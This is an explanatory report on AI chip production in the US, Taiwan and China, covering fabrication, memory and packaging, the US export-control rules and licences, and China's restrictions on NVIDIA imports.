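# US and Chinese AI Chip Production Under Export Controls, and Taiwan's Role in Making American-Designed Chips

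## How an AI chip is made and where each step happens

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. NVIDIA, a Californian company, is the largest seller and, like most American chip designers, owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips, mostly in Taiwan. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the best American-designed chips, to the Taiwanese factories that could make Chinese equivalents, and to much of the machinery needed to make them in China. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, have responded by building their own production chain.

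Many people now describe AI hardware as two ecosystems, one American-designed and one Chinese. Whether that is right depends on which links of the supply chain one looks at, since rival firms can still buy their memory from the same Korean supplier. This section therefore follows NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT from design to data centre. The first computing cluster built on the Ascend 950DT started work in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

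### From drawing to data centre

Engineers first describe in code what the circuit should do. Design software then turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors and wires and checks that it will work. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate this software; the best-known Chinese supplier is Empyrean. The designer then hands the final layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reports that NVIDIA's finance chief told analysts the Rubin GPU had taped out and its silicon was in production at TSMC. A layout follows the rules of one factory's process, so a designer who changes factories must redo much of the physical design.

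The factory, or foundry, starts with a disc of silicon called a wafer. Over several months, it deposits, patterns and etches many layers of material on the wafer, then cuts it into individual pieces called dies. TSMC makes all six chips of Nvidia's Rubin platform, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Announces Full Production of Vera Rubin AI Platform With TSMC Chips*. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

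Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres. The names no longer correspond to any length on the chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. The research group Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P process, used to make Rubin, at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre. It puts SMIC's N+3, used to make the Ascend 950, at 113 million, about half as many.

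Most of that difference comes from lithography, the step that prints the circuit. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate, the reticle, onto a light-sensitive coating. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), whose much shorter wavelength prints the finest layers in fewer passes. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China, so SMIC has to print its finest layers with repeated DUV passes, which is slower and costs more. China is developing its own advanced machines, but Epoch AI does not expect them before 2030.

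Lithography also sets a ceiling on size. One exposure covers about 850 mm², so no single die can be larger than that. Well below the ceiling, yield becomes the constraint: the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on the wafer with density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* escapes them all is roughly

Y = e^(−A × D)

and it falls quickly as dies grow. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two processor dies of about 665 mm² each. The 950 has two of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Suppose a process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an illustrative number, since SMIC publishes none). Then about 26% of the larger dies would work and about 45% of the smaller ones, and each wafer would give some 70% more usable silicon. The price is a smaller processor.

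NVIDIA's Rubin instead joins two dies, each about as big as lithography machines can print, and has 336 billion transistors by NVIDIA's count. Making such large dies requires a foundry with a low defect density, and even then yields can be poor. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) states that low-yielding material for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, reduced the company's profit margin in one quarter of fiscal 2025.

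High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the time a processor spends waiting for data by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. Each Rubin has eight stacks, which together hold 288 gigabytes and deliver 22 terabytes a second, according to TrendForce. Three companies supply NVIDIA with memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The supply chain for American-designed chips therefore depends on South Korea as well as Taiwan.

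Huawei's domestic sources of HBM are CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC, both of which are only beginning to produce it in quantity. The full version of the 950DT has 144 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, less than a fifth of Rubin's. Because HBM is scarce, Huawei also puts the same processor dies into a second chip, the 950PR, with what Epoch AI believes is a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. The 950PR is meant for the stage where a model reads the user's prompt, which needs much arithmetic and comparatively little memory traffic. The HBM goes to the 950DT, which suits the stage where the model writes its answer and must repeatedly fetch its parameters from memory. For the next generation, the 960DT, Huawei has asked prospective customers to find their own HBM, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around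 HBM*, which suggests that Huawei's supply is not secure.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks by placing them side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections that an ordinary circuit board could not hold. NVIDIA uses TSMC's version, CoWoS. Packaging used to be a low-cost step, but it now limits what designers can build. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed reports that Rubin's successor would keep two processor dies per package instead of the rumoured four.

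Packaging matters at least as much to Huawei, which plans to double performance with each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Epoch AI calls Huawei's plan largely a packaging roadmap. Each extra piece adds a chance of failure in assembly, and a failed package wastes good dies and scarce memory.

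Server makers then build the packages into machines. A standard Rubin system is a rack the size of a large refrigerator with 72 Rubin chips, 36 general-purpose processors and 576 stacks of HBM. NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 racks a month, according to a report from a company event in December (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). If all of them are standard Rubin racks, they contain more than 72,000 Rubin chips and 576,000 HBM stacks. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of the assembly, and NVIDIA says 25 factory sites in Taiwan are involved.

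Huawei designs its own systems and makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is meant to link 8,192 chips. This number is not directly comparable to the number in NVIDIA's rack, because any chip in that rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system have to share connections that may be congested. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei's plan to address this in the following generation by moving optical links closer to the processors.

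Software is the last layer. NVIDIA's CUDA, introduced in 2006, lets programmers use the chip's thousands of small processing units without managing each one. NVIDIA says more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and its other tools. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Most AI researchers work in a framework such as PyTorch that runs on top of either, which makes switching between them easier. But the hand-tuned routines that make a large model run fast are specific to one kind of chip, and developers have to rewrite them for the other.

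| Step | American-designed chips | Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | NVIDIA (US) | Huawei (China) |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | Empyrean (China); many Chinese designers also use American programs |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China) |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), EUV and DUV | ASML, DUV only; Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (China) is developing alternatives |
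| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC (China) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Packaging firms such as SJ Semiconductor and JCET (China) |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | Huawei (China) |
| Software on the chip | CUDA, from NVIDIA (US) | CANN, from Huawei (China) |

### Why designers do not own factories

Until the 1980s, a company that designed chips normally made them too. TSMC, founded in 1987, offered to make other companies' chips and sell none of its own, so customers could share their designs without helping a competitor. Companies could now enter the chip business without a factory, and the industry calls such companies fabless.

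Chip designers use foundries because a factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, and few designers sell enough chips to keep one busy year after year. A foundry can pool orders from many designers, so one customer's good year can offset another's bad one. NVIDIA says in its annual filing that outsourcing manufacturing lets it avoid the costs and risks of running factories and concentrate on design and marketing.

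This arrangement makes NVIDIA dependent on its foundries, as the company also tells its shareholders. It has no guaranteed supply, and a foundry may put a competitor's orders first. Qualifying a replacement takes time and money, and the few candidates are geographically close together.

Three companies still make logic chips at the newest nodes: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. TSMC is by far the largest foundry among them. There are so few because each node costs more than the one before. A factory for the newest chips now costs upwards of $20 billion, and its owner has to earn that back before the next node draws away the best-paying customers. The foundry with the most orders also learns fastest how to raise its yield, which brings it more orders. GlobalFoundries in the United States and UMC in Taiwan both stopped pursuing the newest nodes in 2018.

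SMIC is an exception to this pattern. On commercial grounds alone, a foundry that had to print such fine circuits without EUV would probably have stopped where UMC did. But the export controls that keep SMIC from buying EUV machines also keep its Chinese customers from using TSMC, so SMIC has buyers who will accept higher costs and lower yields.

### What two ecosystems would mean

Completely separate supply chains would share no factories, tools, memory, software or customers. Two chains can be separate in some of these respects and still overlap in others.

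The test for factories is whether any Chinese AI chip contains a die from TSMC or Samsung. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC processor dies and Korean HBM in the Ascend 910C, so it failed both this test and the memory test. The 950 should do better on the factory test, since Epoch AI expects it to depend much more heavily on SMIC. Stockpiled memory makes the memory test harder to interpret. A chip assembled today with Korean memory bought in 2024 shows that Huawei relied on Korean suppliers then, but Huawei may no longer rely on them.

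Tools are the hardest requirement for a separate Chinese chip ecosystem to meet. SMIC can make every die in China and still print it on Dutch machines, which need spare parts and servicing for as long as they run. A strict definition of a separate ecosystem would require China to make its own lithography machines, other factory equipment and design software. By that standard, China's chip industry is a restricted branch of a single ecosystem, though it could keep working for years on machines already in place.

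In software, separation would mean that Chinese developers write for CANN or another domestic system and no longer need CUDA. Programs that run on both NVIDIA and Chinese chips keep the two sides connected, as do Chinese laboratories that train models on NVIDIA hardware and serve users from Ascend chips.

In early 2026, NVIDIA described itself as effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre computing, and warned that its absence was helping competitors build followings among developers and customers worldwide. Huawei's new 950DT cluster is for clients outside China. If Huawei succeeds with them, the American and Chinese supply chains will share more customers than before, and the Chinese chain will be stronger. The chains also overlap in server assembly, where NVIDIA (2026) lists the Chinese company Lenovo among the firms building Rubin systems.

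NVIDIA and TSMC publish audited accounts, and NVIDIA names its foundries and memory suppliers, but Chinese firms publish little. Epoch AI had to infer what memory the 950PR uses from a purported photograph of the chip, reasoning that the memory modules sat too far from the processor to be HBM. Smuggling is even harder to document, because the people who know about it have good reason to hide it.

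No single kind of evidence is enough. Legal texts and licensing decisions establish what governments allow, which may differ from what crosses the border. Company records cover Taiwan's side well and China's poorly. A teardown can identify who made a part, but only in the units examined. Production estimates and equipment data fill some of the gap but rely on many assumptions, and an error in SMIC's yield directly affects the estimated number of chips. Trade statistics count only declared goods. Developers' accounts of what they train on can reveal hardware that customs never recorded, though a developer with illegal chips is unlikely to disclose them. Scenario models estimate the effects of events that have not happened, such as the loss of Taiwan's factories, and errors in the input figures affect their results. These sources tend to be wrong in different ways, so agreement between two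 of them is more valuable than a precise figure from either.

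## What the US export rules forbid

In early 2019 Huawei designed phone processors and AI chips and had TSMC make them, much as NVIDIA did with its own chips. Two changes in American law ended that arrangement by September 2020. Later rules restricted Chinese chip designers in general. The earlier ones limited how powerful a chip they could buy or order, and the most recent ones bar most of them from using TSMC's newer processes without a licence.

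### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls on commercial technology. In May 2019 it added Huawei and 68 affiliates to its Entity List. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods covered by the US export regulations needs a licence.

The listing cut Huawei off from many American suppliers but left TSMC free to keep working for it. The rules covered American goods, and foreign goods in which controlled American parts made up more than a set share of the value (25% for China). The processors TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's designs contained almost no American parts, so the rules did not cover them.

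BIS closed this gap in May 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule. The rule can extend US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is a product of American technology. The May 2020 version applied to chips Huawei had designed. In August BIS extended it to nearly any chip Huawei would buy or use, including standard chips designed by other companies. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after mid-May and stopped shipping to it in mid-September.

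For a chip made at TSMC today, the rule works like this:

1. TSMC's factories use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and its customers draw their layouts with American design software. Practically every advanced chip that leaves the factory is therefore a direct product of American technology.
2. That is not enough to bring the chip under US law. The chip must also meet a further condition that BIS has set, such as exceeding a performance limit or being meant for Huawei.
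3. If it does, the chip is subject to the US regulations even though it has never been in the United States, and TSMC needs a US licence to ship it to China.
4. TSMC's duties depend largely on what it knows. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a foundry cannot protect itself by avoiding the question.
5. If TSMC ships without a licence, BIS can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also cut a violator off from American goods, which would be worse for a factory that needs American spare parts to keep running.

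In April 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million fine for selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives after the 2020 change. Seagate had argued that the rule didn't cover its foreign-made drives. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of organisations to which exports require a permit.

BIS has reused the method with other companies. In October 2023 it listed the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads with a note, footnote 4, that applies a foreign direct product rule to them, so a foundry needs a licence to make their chips however weak the chips are. But an Entity listing covers only the organisations it names, so it does not cover a new subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but six weeks later it suspended this extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China.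 BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency prolonged it.

### The performance tests

In October 2022 BIS moved from naming companies to defining a class of chips that no Chinese buyer could have without a licence. It needed a measure of power that did not depend on a chip's brand or number format, and the current version is total processing performance (TPP):

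TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that a chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. In practice, TPP is the speed on the data sheet times the bit length of the numbers. A chip usually runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the two tend to give the same TPP. Where they differ, the exporter must use the higher one. Data sheets often also list a faster speed for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but exporters don't use that speed to calculate TPP.

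The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA's A100, then widely used for training, met both conditions. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a version of the H100 with slower links, called the H800, and could legally sell both new chips in China.

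BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the test of link speed and added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

The purpose was to stop a buyer from assembling many small, efficient chips that each stayed under the TPP limit. Only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors of roughly the 16 nm generation and later counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, old-fashioned silicon. The thresholds for data-centre chips are:

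| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (code 3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (code 3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (code 3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (code 3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters need a licence to send chips in either tier to China, but BIS created an exception for the lower tier that lets them ship if they notify the agency and it does not object. Gaming chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 are exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a similar notice procedure for a few of the most powerful gaming chips.

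Here are the results for four NVIDIA chips and Huawei's newest, using the makers' advertised speeds:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper |
| H100 (2022) | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper |
| H20 (2023) | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| Rubin (2026) | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | about 1,700 | about 82 | Upper |
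| Ascend 950 (2026) | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 | about 800 | about 10 | Upper |

NVIDIA designed the H20 around the 2023 thresholds. It performs 148 trillion operations a second, and at 150 trillion it would have been in the lower tier. It is essentially an H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. Because it still has the H100's large die, its density is also below 3.2.

TPP also doesn't measure memory bandwidth. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35, so it can match or beat the H100 when a model is generating its answer. The US government started requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, without changing the thresholds. BIS included a memory limit when it relaxed its policy in January 2026. According to the Federal Register (2026), it now considers applications for China case by case if a chip has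 a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies for this review, but Rubin's TPP is more than six times the limit.

Another change also matters for the separation of the supply chains. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence wherever in the world it takes delivery. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026 because some exporters could have read its retreat from a later rule as a retreat from this one too. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarises the guidance.

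In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The limit is 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of memory, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The foreign direct product rule also applies to HBM, so SK Hynix and Samsung need an American licence to sell it to China from their Korean factories. The same package tightened controls on chipmaking equipment.

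### A Chinese designer's order at TSMC

TPP is a poor test for a foundry to apply. A finished chip's speed depends on how fast its owner runs the dies and how many go into one package, and TSMC, which makes the dies, may have to rely on what the customer tells it about both. This weakness became obvious in late 2024, when dies that TSMC had made for the Chinese company Sophgo were found in Huawei's AI chips.

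BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm generation or newer belongs to the upper tier and is meant for data centres. The chip needs a licence unless there is evidence to the contrary.

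The easiest way to avoid the restrictions is to be a trusted designer. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, which companies must apply to join, as BIS (2026) explained in a rule published in April. Authorised designers, a second class, are not on the list but meet set criteria, chiefly a headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country and no Chinese parent. The scheme requires extra paperwork. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) mentions new reports to BIS and a standard form for vetting customers.

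Everyone else had to rely on a transistor count, which had to be under 30 billion for the whole package. The foundry multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre, then adds the results. BIS planned to raise the limit for chips without HBM to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a foundry can calculate it from its own records.

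The foundry also had to package the chip itself, outside China, or send it to an approved packaging company that would confirm the count. Otherwise, a customer could declare one die and then join four in one package. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the list of approved packagers has 24 names, six of them Korean, and mainly small designers without approved status used this route.

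Suppose that in mid-2026 a designer in Shanghai, not on the Entity List, wanted TSMC to make a 300 mm² AI chip at 7 nm. That process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the count would be

300 × 91 million ≈ 27 billion

and the chip would pass, provided TSMC or an approved company packaged it. Passing only removed the presumption, however, and the ordinary performance tests still applied. A die of 300 mm² with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 5.3, which puts it in the lower tier. To need no licence or notice at all, the chip would have to stay under 1,600, about a third of an A100. The law thus allowed a Chinese company to have real AI chips made in Taiwan, but only weak ones, and it would have had to buy many of them.

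BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule (one that takes effect at once, with public comments afterwards), closed that route to designers from certain countries on 19 November 2026. 이 explains that a designer can no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption, whoever does the packaging, if it or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer now needs approved or authorised status to overcome it. According to 이, the rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia and splitting an AI chip into pieces that each stay under the limit.

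The approved list includes NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek but no company from mainland China, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The Shanghai designer would therefore need a licence for the same 300 mm² chip. The more lenient review of January 2026 would be little help. One of its conditions caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half its shipments to American customers, which a Chinese design with no American customers cannot meet.

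TSMC acted within days, halting affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had a licence, according to two people familiar with its instructions cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Chinese designers could generally still use its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, provided the chips used neither HBM nor advanced packaging. The presumption does not extend to 28 nm, so those two conditions look like extra caution by TSMC. The company also told staff to check customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders placed through firms in Taiwan, the United States, Europe or Japan.

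The rule affects many chips that have little to do with AI. At 16 nm, a foundry fits roughly 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even a die of the maximum size, 850 mm², has only about 25 billion. Any single-die chip at that node therefore used to fall below the transistor limit. Chinese designers now need a licence for all such chips, and Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, reports a threat to chips for phones, televisions and cars. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still narrow the rule.

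It is hard to tell from the rule how many Chinese AI chips the change will stop. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify under what arrangements. Under the regulation then in force, their chips may have passed the count and the performance tests, as the example above would have, or the designers may have misdescribed them.

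### Chips and computing outside China

The due diligence changes are one part of the November rule, which is mostly about American-designed chips in other countries. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. It also calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, following a presidential order.

Exporters now need a licence to send controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be passed on to someone else. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS says it may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or Entity listings if a country tolerates evasion.

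The control on data centres departs further from earlier policy. Until now, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could legally rent one abroad. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule leaves most of that opinion in place and regulates the chips instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

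"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size that leading American laboratories were building in 2024, has more than 130 times the computing power that the limit allows. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting a large training cluster, but it still allows the company to run smaller experiments and serve a modest number of users.

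It takes far fewer of the newer chips to cross the line. Rubin chips have a TPP of 140,000 each, so 86 are enough. One standard rack of 72 stays under the line, but two racks exceed it. However, NVIDIA also advertises a higher speed of 50,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin when it is running models, which relies on compressing data along the way. If that speed counts, a single rack has a total TPP of 14.4 million and needs a licence.

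An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites because, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold also applies to linked data centres, which are networked to share resources and balance work as one. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence once it takes on a large Chinese customer. The rule also sets no minimum share of American content, so building a controlled chip into a foreign-made server does not exempt it.

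BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers and posts for social media users, and reviews other applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could block their next order of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so lawyers will probably argue over what the law required of operators before November.

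Finally, the rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued that earlier rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the parameters of the most capable closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

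BIS kept two pieces: a licence exception that helps companies move controlled chips between factories during manufacture, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Without that reach, BIS would have much less control over a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a server company sells to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, because the chip may never pass through the United States.

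### The guidance on using Ascend chips

All these rules concern what China may buy, order or rent, but on 13 May 2025 BIS also issued guidance on chips that China makes itself. The guidance rests on an old provision, General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from selling, financing, servicing or using an item subject to the regulations if they know that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it.

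BIS reasoned that a Chinese-designed chip above the performance thresholds was probably designed with American software or made with American machines, as almost all advanced chips are. The foreign direct product rule would then apply, and someone in the supply chain would have needed a licence. This is true even if SMIC makes the chip in Shanghai and transfers it to Huawei in Shenzhen, because the regulations cover transfers within a country. BIS had probably not granted a licence, so anyone who used the chip risked a penalty.

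The guidance named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The 950 came later, but its TPP of about 8,000 is above the threshold of 4,800, so the same reasoning would apply. BIS made an exception for laboratories and others who obtain a chip only to test it or take it apart.

BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules. The agency soon dropped those words and described the document as a warning about risks. China's commerce ministry replied that companies that helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A foreign company with business in both countries therefore had reason to avoid Ascend chips without saying why.

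If BIS is right about how Huawei's Ascend chips are made, much of the company's AI business since 2020 has broken American law. SMIC kept making the chips, Chinese companies kept buying them, and Huawei now also supplies them to clients abroad.

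## Which chips Washington has licensed and Beijing has let in

US law allows companies to sell advanced AI chips to China only with a licence, and American officials have changed how they treat applications several times since 2025. Chinese officials then decide whether the licensed chips may enter the country, and in 2026 they kept out far more than they let in.

### The H20

After each round of American rules, NVIDIA made a weaker chip for China, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20. This worked until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company that the H20 also needed a licence, although it was below every published threshold. NVIDIA had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, because it had designed the chip for China and there was little demand elsewhere.

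In July NVIDIA announced that the US government had promised to grant licences. Fortune (2025) dates the first ones to that month, while NVIDIA's annual report dates them to August. President Trump then announced that NVIDIA and its American rival AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In late August Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief, told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring this. Such a regulation would have faced legal problems, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

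Kress also said that NVIDIA could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet. By February 2026 the company had sold about $60 million under the new licences. Washington had allowed sales again, but by then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy.

### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory.

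The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Shipments to China are capped at half the product's American shipments, so sending 600,000 H200s to China would require 1.2 million to be shipped in the United States. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and that making the chips will not divert foundry capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users. The second certification mainly concerns TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

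The Chinese customer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, justified the change in an agency press release by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

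NVIDIA received its first H200 licence in February 2026, for small quantities. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, among them Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and by mid-July it had added three more, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. The buyers' names come from Reuters reports in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026); the department gave Congress its list of applications in confidence. Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that "very few" H200s had reached China. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

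Shipments grew in the autumn and then stopped. On 17 November Kress, by then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer sending China licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The US government has not announced that it has revoked any licence. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a 2 December analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, still treated a rollback of the H200 licences as a possible future policy. Three days earlier, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said that controls would tighten if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). So in early December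 the January policy is still in force, but NVIDIA is shipping nothing under it.

### The 25% duty between Taiwan and China

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States. Officials still presume refusal for shipments from anywhere else, including those sent directly from Taiwan to China. A licensed H200 therefore has to go from Taiwan to the United States, where the laboratory does its testing, and then back across the Pacific to China.

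The US government collects its 25% as an import duty when the chips enter the United States. A presidential proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposed the duty on certain advanced chips from 15 January, the day BIS's new policy began. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, public agencies and most other domestic uses. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the duty therefore falls mainly on chips that are not intended for use in the United States.

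Importers who re-export goods can usually reclaim most of the duty through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. On a chip with a declared value of $20,000, the Treasury keeps the $5,000 duty even if Chinese customs officers refuse to admit the chip.

A duty is easier to defend in court than the 15% revenue share, because Congress has given the president power to restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation's stated aim is to get more chips made in America. A critic could still call the duty an export tax, since it exempts nearly all goods except those that will be re-exported. Unlike the revenue share, the 25% duty applies to the value declared at the border, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

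### How Beijing kept the chips out

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track or disable it. NVIDIA denied there were any. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told the largest internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip NVIDIA had designed for China. In October, the newspaper reported that customs officers at major ports had begun checking shipments to make sure companies obeyed.

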